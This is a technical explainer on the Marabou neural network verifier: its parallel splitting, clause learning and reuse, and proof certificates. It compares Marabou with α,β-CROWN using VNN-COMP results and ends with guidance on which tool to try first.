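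Marabou can also use polarity to choose which part to try first. If the polarity is positive, the active part has the wider range and is more likely to contain a counterexample, so Marabou starts there.

The 2020 tests used 680 queries, with a time limit of one hour each. Some runs used one processor and the others used eight. Marabou still used Reluplex at the time, so the results measure how much splitting helped, not how fast the current solver is.

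| Configuration | Collision avoidance (180) | Taxiway position (200) | Digits (300) | All (680) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, one core | 141 | 175 | 151 | 467 |
| Input splitting | 175 | 144 | 97 | 416 |
| ReLU splitting | 170 | 181 | 203 | 554 |
| Best combination | 176 | 184 | 214 | 574 |
| Neurify | 172 | 181 | 180 | 533 |

Input splitting with eight cores solved fewer queries on the two image-based groups than one core without splitting. The best combination used input splitting for collision avoidance and ReLU splitting for the rest, chose which part to try first by polarity, and ran iterative propagation before the search. Neurify, a competing parallel verifier, was much faster on the queries it could solve, taking about 24,000 seconds in total for 533 queries, while Marabou's best combination took about 172,000 for 574.

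Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, found an even larger difference between the two kinds of splitting. The networks they verified use the sign function, which outputs only −1 or 1, and they extended polarity to this function. On 500 robustness queries about a digit classifier, Marabou solved 458 with polarity-based splitting and 218 with input splitting, which was then the default. Marabou 2.0 uses input splitting by default only for networks with at most ten inputs.

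Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues also ran split-and-conquer on Amazon's cloud with up to 1,000 workers. They chose five of the hardest UNSAT collision-avoidance queries that Marabou could solve within two hours on four cores. The initial time limit was 5 seconds, and N rose from 4 to 16 as they added workers. Running time fell at a steady rate until there were more than a hundred workers, and levelled off only when runs took a few minutes. These results are encouraging, but they cover only five queries and only input splitting. The researchers left ReLU splitting at that scale for future work.

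### Portfolio mode

Portfolio mode relies on the randomness of DeepSoI, which may lead one processor to a counterexample early. This is most useful on SAT queries, where only one processor has to find a counterexample. On an UNSAT query, every processor has to build a complete proof, so the gain is limited to the difference in time between an average search and the fastest one. Wu and colleagues do not report separate results for this mode in their 2024 description of Marabou 2.0. They were still working on an interface for portfolios that vary more than the seed.

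### Reuse within one search

"Incremental solving" can mean reusing earlier results between the states of one search, between the LPs that DeepSoI solves at one state, or between separate queries. Marabou 2.0 supports the first two.

Marabou saves the most work between search states by using the auxiliary variables described earlier, which turn a case split on a ReLU into a change of bounds. The same idea works for other piecewise-linear functions. For m = max(p, q), Marabou adds the variables d₁ = m − p and d₂ = m − q, neither of which can be negative. Setting the upper bound of d₁ to 0 makes m equal p, and doing the same for d₂ makes m equal q.

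Marabou also has to undo these changes when it leaves one branch for another. It stores bounds and phases in context-dependent data structures, an idea from the general-purpose solver CVC4. Each case split opens a new level, and backtracking restores the values stored at the earlier level, so Marabou no longer copies the whole simplex table at each split. Across 745 queries, median peak memory fell from 604 MB in an early version to 57 MB in version 2.0, although the drop reflects all the changes in version 2.0.

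Within DeepSoI, the saving comes from starting each LP at the solution of the previous one.

Many applications involve a long series of similar queries about one network. As described in 2024, Marabou 2.0 started each query from scratch, and reusing results between queries was only a plan.

### Reusing conflicts across queries

In March 2026, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, presented a method for this and implemented it in Marabou. The four researchers, who include Haoze Wu and Guy Katz, work at the Hebrew University and Amherst College. Their method stores conflict clauses, each of which records a combination of ReLU phases that cannot occur in any solution. The search tree for query A in the previous section has three UNSAT leaves, which give three clauses:

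- ReLU 1 cannot be inactive.
- ReLU 1 cannot be active while ReLU 2 is inactive.
- ReLU 1 and ReLU 2 cannot both be active.

Suppose the next query is whether y can reach 2.8. The first clause forces ReLU 1 to be active, and ReLU 2 can then be neither inactive nor active. The solver can therefore use the clauses to prove UNSAT at the root, without a case split.

Using the same clauses for query B, which asks whether y can reach 1.5, would give a wrong answer. The counterexample at (1, 0) makes both ReLUs active, so the third clause would exclude it.

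Clauses are safe to reuse when the new query is a refinement of the old one, meaning that both concern the same network and the new input and output regions lie inside the old ones. To see why, suppose a combination of phases is impossible in the old query, but some input x solves the new query with those phases. Then x and its output lie in the old input and output regions. The phases depend only on the network and x, so x also solves the old query with the same phases, which is a contradiction.

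In the example, the clauses aren't needed, because if y cannot reach 2.5, it cannot reach 2.8 either. They are more useful when the earlier query was SAT or timed out, because its result doesn't settle the narrower query but the clauses still rule out parts of the search.

A search can produce many clauses, so Elsaleh and colleagues apply them with CaDiCaL, a SAT solver, which is a program for formulas whose variables can only be true or false. At the start of each query, CaDiCaL loads the clauses from all earlier queries that the new one refines. At each search state, Marabou first tightens the bounds and then passes the known phases to CaDiCaL. If these phases contradict the clauses, Marabou abandons that state. Otherwise, CaDiCaL may deduce further phases, which Marabou adds as new constraints. Whenever Marabou proves that a state is UNSAT, it records the phases chosen there as a new clause,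 unless it already has a shorter clause that covers them.

### What reuse saved

Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

| Task | Average measured | Without reuse | With reuse | Clauses recorded | Times clauses had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | Seconds | 315.6 | 233.5 | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting | Seconds | 84.1 | 43.9 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Explanations | Pixels kept | 848.5 | 844.2 | 92.1 | 2.3 |

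The last column counts both abandoned states and phases that CaDiCaL worked out.

The first task was to find, to within 0.001, the largest change to an image that cannot alter its label. The program tries different sizes of change, or radii, much like a binary search, and each query can reuse clauses from queries with larger radii. The tests covered 1,000 digit images and a network with two layers of 256 ReLUs. Reuse raised the number of images solved from 160 to 185, so more than 80% still timed out.

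The input-splitting queries came from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. Each query started with a limit of 5 seconds, which grew by a factor of 1.5 with each division. Reuse fits this setting best because each half of a divided query is a refinement of the whole. When a call times out, the program passes its clauses to both halves, so the time is not entirely wasted. With reuse, the program solved all 491 queries, compared with 489 without it, and the average time nearly halved. The researchers left out another 189 queries that finished within the first limit and so needed no division. Including them would barely change the result. The program solved the pieces one after another, so the experiment does not show how well reuse works across parallel processors.

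The third task was to find a small set of pixels that fixes a traffic-sign classifier's answer, whatever values the other pixels take. The program tries to free groups of pixels. If a group cannot be freed, it tries a smaller one, and the new query is a refinement of the last. If the group can be freed, the next query frees other pixels as well, so it is not a refinement and cannot reuse the last query's clauses. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse, and the averages cover only those. The final explanations were almost the same size with and without reuse, although after about 20 seconds the version with reuse tended to shrink them faster.

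Reuse is not worthwhile if the queries are so easy that they need few case splits, or if each new query widens the region or changes the network. Recording clauses also takes time, and in the first 20 seconds of the explanation task the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead. The clauses could be shorter. Each one lists all the phases chosen on the way to an UNSAT state, including those that played no part in the contradiction, and a longer clause rules out fewer combinations of phases.

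### Learning clauses within one query

Solvers for logical formulas have long used conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which uses clauses to avoid repeating work within a single query. Marabou 2.0 did not have CDCL, but its developers were working on it and had introduced context-dependent data structures partly for that purpose.

An outside group built the first version around Marabou. In *DeepCDCL*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used some threads to search and others to shorten the resulting clauses, which all the search threads could then use. They separated the two jobs because shortening a clause was slow. In one example, Marabou explored 179 states and DeepCDCL explored 17. DeepCDCL solved 47 more UNSAT queries than Marabou overall, but six fewer SAT queries on the digit networks. Liu and colleagues explain the lower SAT count by noting that DeepCDCL stays in a branch without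 solutions until it has ruled out the whole branch, while Marabou's threads search more widely.

Marabou's developers found a way to get short clauses with less computation. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing unnecessary steps from Marabou's UNSAT proofs and suggests using the same analysis to learn clauses. *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) does this in PICID, a verifier that combines Marabou with CaDiCaL. When a state is UNSAT, PICID checks which bounds the proof uses and keeps only the phases responsible for those bounds.

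Suppose a search on query A makes ReLU 2 active and then ReLU 1 inactive. Then h₁ = 0, and h₂ was at most 2 from the start, so y cannot reach 2.5. A simple clause would exclude only this combination of two phases. But the proof never uses the phase of ReLU 2, so PICID can learn that ReLU 1 cannot be inactive at all. This also rules out the branch where both ReLUs are inactive, which the search has not yet visited.

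Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. The table gives SAT and UNSAT answers separately for the three largest of their four sets of queries:

| Queries | Marabou with proofs | PICID, one core | PICID, 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (180) | 40 SAT, 82 UNSAT | 42 SAT, 95 UNSAT | 45 SAT, 110 UNSAT |
| Text classifiers (1,080) | 578 SAT, 202 UNSAT | 620 SAT, 246 UNSAT | 632 SAT, 263 UNSAT |
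| Digits (540) | 36 SAT, 165 UNSAT | 25 SAT, 209 UNSAT | 54 SAT, 215 UNSAT |

Clause learning increased the number of UNSAT answers in every set. On one core, it reduced the number of counterexamples found for the digit networks, and DeepCDCL also found fewer.

The 16-core runs used split-and-conquer and were only about 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as one core on UNSAT queries that every method solved. These were the easier queries, so there was less to gain from splitting them. The processors also did not share clauses, so each had to learn its own. Isac and colleagues plan to add clause sharing.

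Unlike Marabou 2.0, PICID leaves out symbolic bound methods such as DeepPoly, because their results are hard to turn into detailed proofs. NeuralSAT, a competing verifier that learns clauses and uses these methods, solved all 180 collision-avoidance queries, while PICID solved 155 on 16 cores.

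## Checking the answer and choosing between Marabou and α,β-CROWN

A verifier can contain bugs, so its users need a way to check its answers. Checking a SAT answer is easy, but checking an UNSAT answer is much harder.

### Rerunning a counterexample

A SAT answer comes with an input, so it can be checked by running the network on that input. Query B is whether y can reach 1.5. The input (1, 0) gives an output of 2, so the SAT answer is correct even if the search had bugs.

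Rounding complicates the check when the output is very close to the limit. Suppose a query asks whether y can reach 2.00005. The true maximum is 2, so the correct answer is UNSAT. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the input (1, 0) would pass, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026:

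- The input must satisfy the query's constraints exactly.
- The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files.
- If the output also satisfies the constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct and any UNSAT answer to the same query is wrong.
- If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but its answer does not count against tools that answered UNSAT.

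The last rule allows for verifiers that do the same additions in a different order from ONNX Runtime and so round differently. Rounding can still affect the check, because the reference output is also rounded. For a deployed network, the safest check is to rerun the counterexample in the software that runs the network.

### Checking a proof

An UNSAT answer can't be checked by testing a single input, so Marabou can record a proof as it searches. The proof is a tree that follows the case splits, and each leaf holds weights showing that its subproblem has no solution. This relies on Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction.

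Take query A, which asks whether y can reach 2.5, and the leaf where both ReLUs are active. The equations there are

y − h₁ − h₂ = 0,

h₁ − z₁ = 0,

h₂ − z₂ = 0,

z₁ − x₁ − x₂ = 0,

z₂ − x₁ + x₂ = 0.

Adding the equations, each with a weight of 1, cancels almost everything and leaves y − 2x₁ = 0. But y is at least 2.5 and x₁ is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.5 and cannot equal 0. The checker only has to do this addition and compare the result with the bounds, regardless of how the solver found the weights.

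The leaf where ReLU 1 is inactive needs one more step because its proof uses the bound h₂ ≤ 2. This bound follows from z₂ ≤ 2 only because h₂ is the ReLU of z₂, so Marabou stores it as a lemma, with separate weights that prove z₂ ≤ 2. The checker confirms every lemma and every leaf in the tree.

Wu and colleagues report certificates for 113 of 180 queries about the ACAS-Xu collision-avoidance networks. These were the first certificates for that set, and producing and checking them added little running time. The proofs had over 1.46 million leaves. Marabou's own checker confirmed more than 99.99% of them, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the remaining 150 or so at most.

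Marabou certified 113 of the 180 standard ACAS-Xu queries, but a query with a counterexample cannot have a certificate. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists 47 counterexamples among 186 ACAS-Xu queries, which are the standard 180 and six others. At least 41 of the 180 are therefore SAT, so Marabou certified over 80% of the queries that could have a certificate.

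Proof mode does not work with parallel solving, the round and clip functions, or any function that is not piecewise linear. The proof checker is ordinary software without a formal proof of correctness. In 2024, a more precise checker with such a proof was still in development.

Marabou has given wrong answers on some of the excluded functions. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the competition version passed queries about vision transformers, which contain softmax and products, to Gurobi. The developers of α,β-CROWN discovered that Gurobi could report "infeasible" where a counterexample should exist, an error that proof mode could not have caught.

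The competition's organisers hope to eventually require proofs for UNSAT answers. For now, they rely partly on queries with known answers, such as 100 networks built from logical formulas, half of them satisfiable. In 2026 they recorded one result from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

### How α,β-CROWN bounds a query

α,β-CROWN, whose development Huan Zhang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign now leads, won every VNN-COMP from 2023 to 2026. Like Marabou, it uses branch and bound, but it settles most subproblems with bound propagation instead of an LP solver. It starts with the DeepPoly/CROWN analysis and then improves the bounds.

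The α in the name refers to the slopes of the lower lines. In the two-neuron example, the lower bound on y is −2 times the larger slope, so slopes of 1 gave only y ≥ −2, while slopes of 0 gave the exact bound, y ≥ 0. α,β-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent. It calculates how the bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes slightly in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so it can stop at any point and still have a correct bound. Query A's bound doesn't improve, because it uses only the upper lines.

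The β refers to multipliers that bring case splits into the bound. Suppose the search is in the half where ReLU 1 is active. There h₁ = z₁ and h₂ ≥ 0, so y ≥ z₁ = x₁ + x₂. Plain substitution would put in x₁ = x₂ = −1 and return −2, but at that input z₁ is negative, so it does not belong to this half. β-CROWN subtracts βz₁, where β is at least 0. Since z₁ cannot be negative in this half, the new expression is still a lower bound:

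y ≥ z₁ − βz₁ = (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂).

With β = 1 the bound rises from −2 to 0, the true minimum. The tool tunes α and β together. (In Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, the multipliers for splits are μ and τ, and β has a different role.)

These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do for many subproblems at once. In each round, α,β-CROWN takes a batch of open subproblems, splits each one and bounds all the halves together.

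### Adding cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that removes false solutions but keeps every true one. Cuts about phases use an indicator p for each ReLU, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. The relaxation also allows any value between 0 and 1, and requires h ≤ u·p, where u is the upper bound on z. In query A, this means h₁ ≤ 2p₁ and h₂ ≤ 2p₂.

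Now suppose the search has proved that the two ReLUs cannot both be active. The corresponding cut is p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1, and it gives

y = h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2(p₁ + p₂) ≤ 2.

This settles query A without another split. A conflict clause with the same content would have no effect until the search fixed one of the phases.

GCP-CROWN, an algorithm inside α,β-CROWN, can use any linear cut in bound propagation. It originally took its cuts from a MILP solver, which may find none in time on a large network. Zhou and colleagues' BICCOS method instead derives cuts from subproblems that the search has already proved UNSAT.

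Such a cut is often useless in the tree that produced it, because the other branches already have a different phase for at least one of the ReLUs. BICCOS therefore shortens and strengthens the cut by dropping phases that contributed little and checking that the bound still proves UNSAT. It also explores several shallow trees before the main search, so that a cut from one tree can help in another.

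Zhou and colleagues compared the versions on the same hardware. On oval22, a benchmark of smaller image classifiers, β-CROWN verified 20 queries without cuts, 25 with MILP cuts and 26 with BICCOS. On the larger TinyImageNet classifiers, the numbers were 135, 134 and 140, so bound propagation and case splits were enough for most of the queries verified there.

### What Marabou's linear programs add

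Marabou also runs DeepPoly/CROWN at every search state, but it then passes the subproblem to an LP solver, which uses the full triangle relaxation of each ReLU. If the triangles are fixed and there are no cuts, tuning α and β can at best match the LP's bound. However, α,β-CROWN also tunes the bounds on intermediate neurons, which can shrink the triangles. With smaller triangles and cuts, its final bound can be tighter than a plain LP's.

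An LP solver takes longer per subproblem, but it also returns a value for every neuron, which DeepSoI needs to look for a counterexample. Marabou does this work on CPUs, and in 2024 GPU support for its bound analyses was still only planned.

Marabou's other strength is the range of queries it accepts. Researchers have used it to find the smallest change to a network's weights that corrects a mistake, and to remove neurons while provably keeping the output within a set margin. They have also verified networks that use integer arithmetic by encoding the rounding by hand. Vehicle, a language for stating properties of larger systems that contain neural networks, uses Marabou as its default verifier because Marabou's input is flexible.

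α,β-CROWN has advantages here too. It can split on curved functions such as sine, whereas Marabou can only relax softmax and products. It has also caught up on some unusual queries. Four of the six benchmarks in the 2026 competition's extended track existed only in VNN-LIB 2.0, the format that allows several networks in one query, and α,β-CROWN had the top score on all six.

### Marabou 2.0 against an early version

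Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries. These covered loops in robot navigation, haze on traffic-sign images, activation patterns in ACAS-Xu networks and explanations for a digit classifier. Each run was limited to one core, 8 GB of memory and one hour, and used no external solver.

Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as the early version on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. The change in speed varied widely, especially on SAT queries. Marabou 2.0 found one robot loop in 0.5 seconds, compared with 1,763 for the early version, but it took 25.5 seconds to find another that the early version found in 0.2. It also finished several UNSAT robot queries within 15 minutes, while the early version ran out of time on them. The test compares whole programs, so it does not show which changes mattered most.

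### The competition record

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer within the time limit, regardless of speed, and deducts 150 for a wrong one. On each benchmark, the best tool scores 100 and the others score proportionally. The total across benchmarks decides the ranking.

In 2023, α,β-CROWN solved 721 queries and Marabou solved 594. Marabou came second of seven and was the best tool without a GPU. Part of its lead over lower-ranked tools came from entering more benchmarks. It entered ten, while nnenum and NNV, two other CPU tools, entered six each.

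Marabou entered the 2024 competition with the same code and came third of eight. It dropped to fourth when the organisers corrected the results of NeuralSAT, which had given correct answers in the wrong format. Marabou was no longer the best CPU tool, because PyRAT, a closed-source verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, scored higher on the same type of machine.

The results for individual benchmarks are more useful than the rank. This table gives SAT and UNSAT answers for eight of the twelve in the main track:

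| Benchmark (queries) | Inputs | Parameters | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS-Xu (186) | 5 | 13,000 | 45 SAT, 134 UNSAT | 47 SAT, 139 UNSAT |
| Aircraft taxiing (60) | 4 | 203,000 | 1 SAT, 59 UNSAT | 1 SAT, 59 UNSAT |
| Aircraft part lifetime (62) | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 32 SAT, 30 UNSAT | 32 SAT, 30 UNSAT |
| CORA image classifiers (180) | 784–3,072 | 575,000–1.1 million | 134 SAT, 22 UNSAT | 134 SAT, 24 UNSAT |
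| Indoor camera movement (100) | 5,376 | 466,000–7.4 million | 7 SAT, 46 UNSAT | 7 SAT, 91 UNSAT |
| Databases and video streaming (194) | 1–308 | 33,000–37 million | 0 SAT, 24 UNSAT | 0 SAT, 194 UNSAT |
| CIFAR-100 images (200) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 30 SAT, 0 UNSAT | 32 SAT, 117 UNSAT |
| TinyImageNet images (200) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 43 SAT, 0 UNSAT | 43 SAT, 131 UNSAT |

Marabou and α,β-CROWN performed nearly equally on the first four benchmarks. On the two largest sets of image classifiers, Marabou found almost every counterexample that α,β-CROWN found but proved no properties.

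Marabou also received 402 penalties on a benchmark of 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers, which reduced its score there to zero. Brix and colleagues put wrong answers and missing counterexamples in the same category, so the penalties may not have come from faulty reasoning by Marabou. The penalties also did not affect its rank, since counting all 402 answers as correct would raise its total from 751 to about 851, still behind PyRAT's 1,001.

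Marabou has not been ranked in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) since 2024. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven other tools, and the 2026 competition ranked 13. α,β-CROWN won in 2026 with 2,344.0 points. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6.

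The rankings compare tools run on machines of equal price but different hardware. In 2023 and 2024, Marabou ran on 64 virtual CPUs, while α,β-CROWN had 32 and a GPU. Teams could propose benchmarks, choose which ones to enter, and tune their tools. α,β-CROWN's developers supplied the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets and removed queries that plain CROWN could prove. This made the sets harder for Marabou, which uses CROWN-style bounds by default. Scores are also scaled so that a benchmark of 21 queries counts as much as one of 1,080.

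Even so, the gap on large networks is too wide for these choices to explain. The record offers much less evidence about queries with unusual constraints, and none about certificates, which earn no points.

### Which tool to try first

Network size matters most for standard robustness queries, but the other requirements can rule a tool out:

| Situation | Try first | Reason | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
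| Image classifier with millions of parameters | α,β-CROWN | It proved 248 CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet queries in 2024, and Marabou proved none. | It timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries about robustly trained classifiers, with 1,000 seconds for each. |
| Small network with few inputs | Either | Results were close on ACAS-Xu. Marabou starts faster (1.1 seconds against 7.0), which helps with long series of easy queries. | Few inputs do not guarantee an easy query. Marabou solved only 24 of the 194 database and streaming queries. |
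| No GPU | Marabou | It is open source, runs without a commercial licence and was the best CPU tool in 2023. | PyRAT overtook it on CPUs in 2024, and nnenum solved more ACAS-Xu queries (185 against 179). |
| Constraints on hidden neurons, or rounding inside the network | Marabou | Its Python interface accepts these constraints directly. | Proof mode does not support rounding, so those UNSAT answers come without a certificate. |
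| Softmax, products or sine | α,β-CROWN | It can split on these functions as well as relax them. | It solved only 84 of 200 vision-transformer queries in 2024. |
| Certificate for an UNSAT answer | Marabou in proof mode | A separate checker can confirm every leaf of the proof. | It cannot use parallel solving, and it left some provable ACAS-Xu queries without a certificate. |
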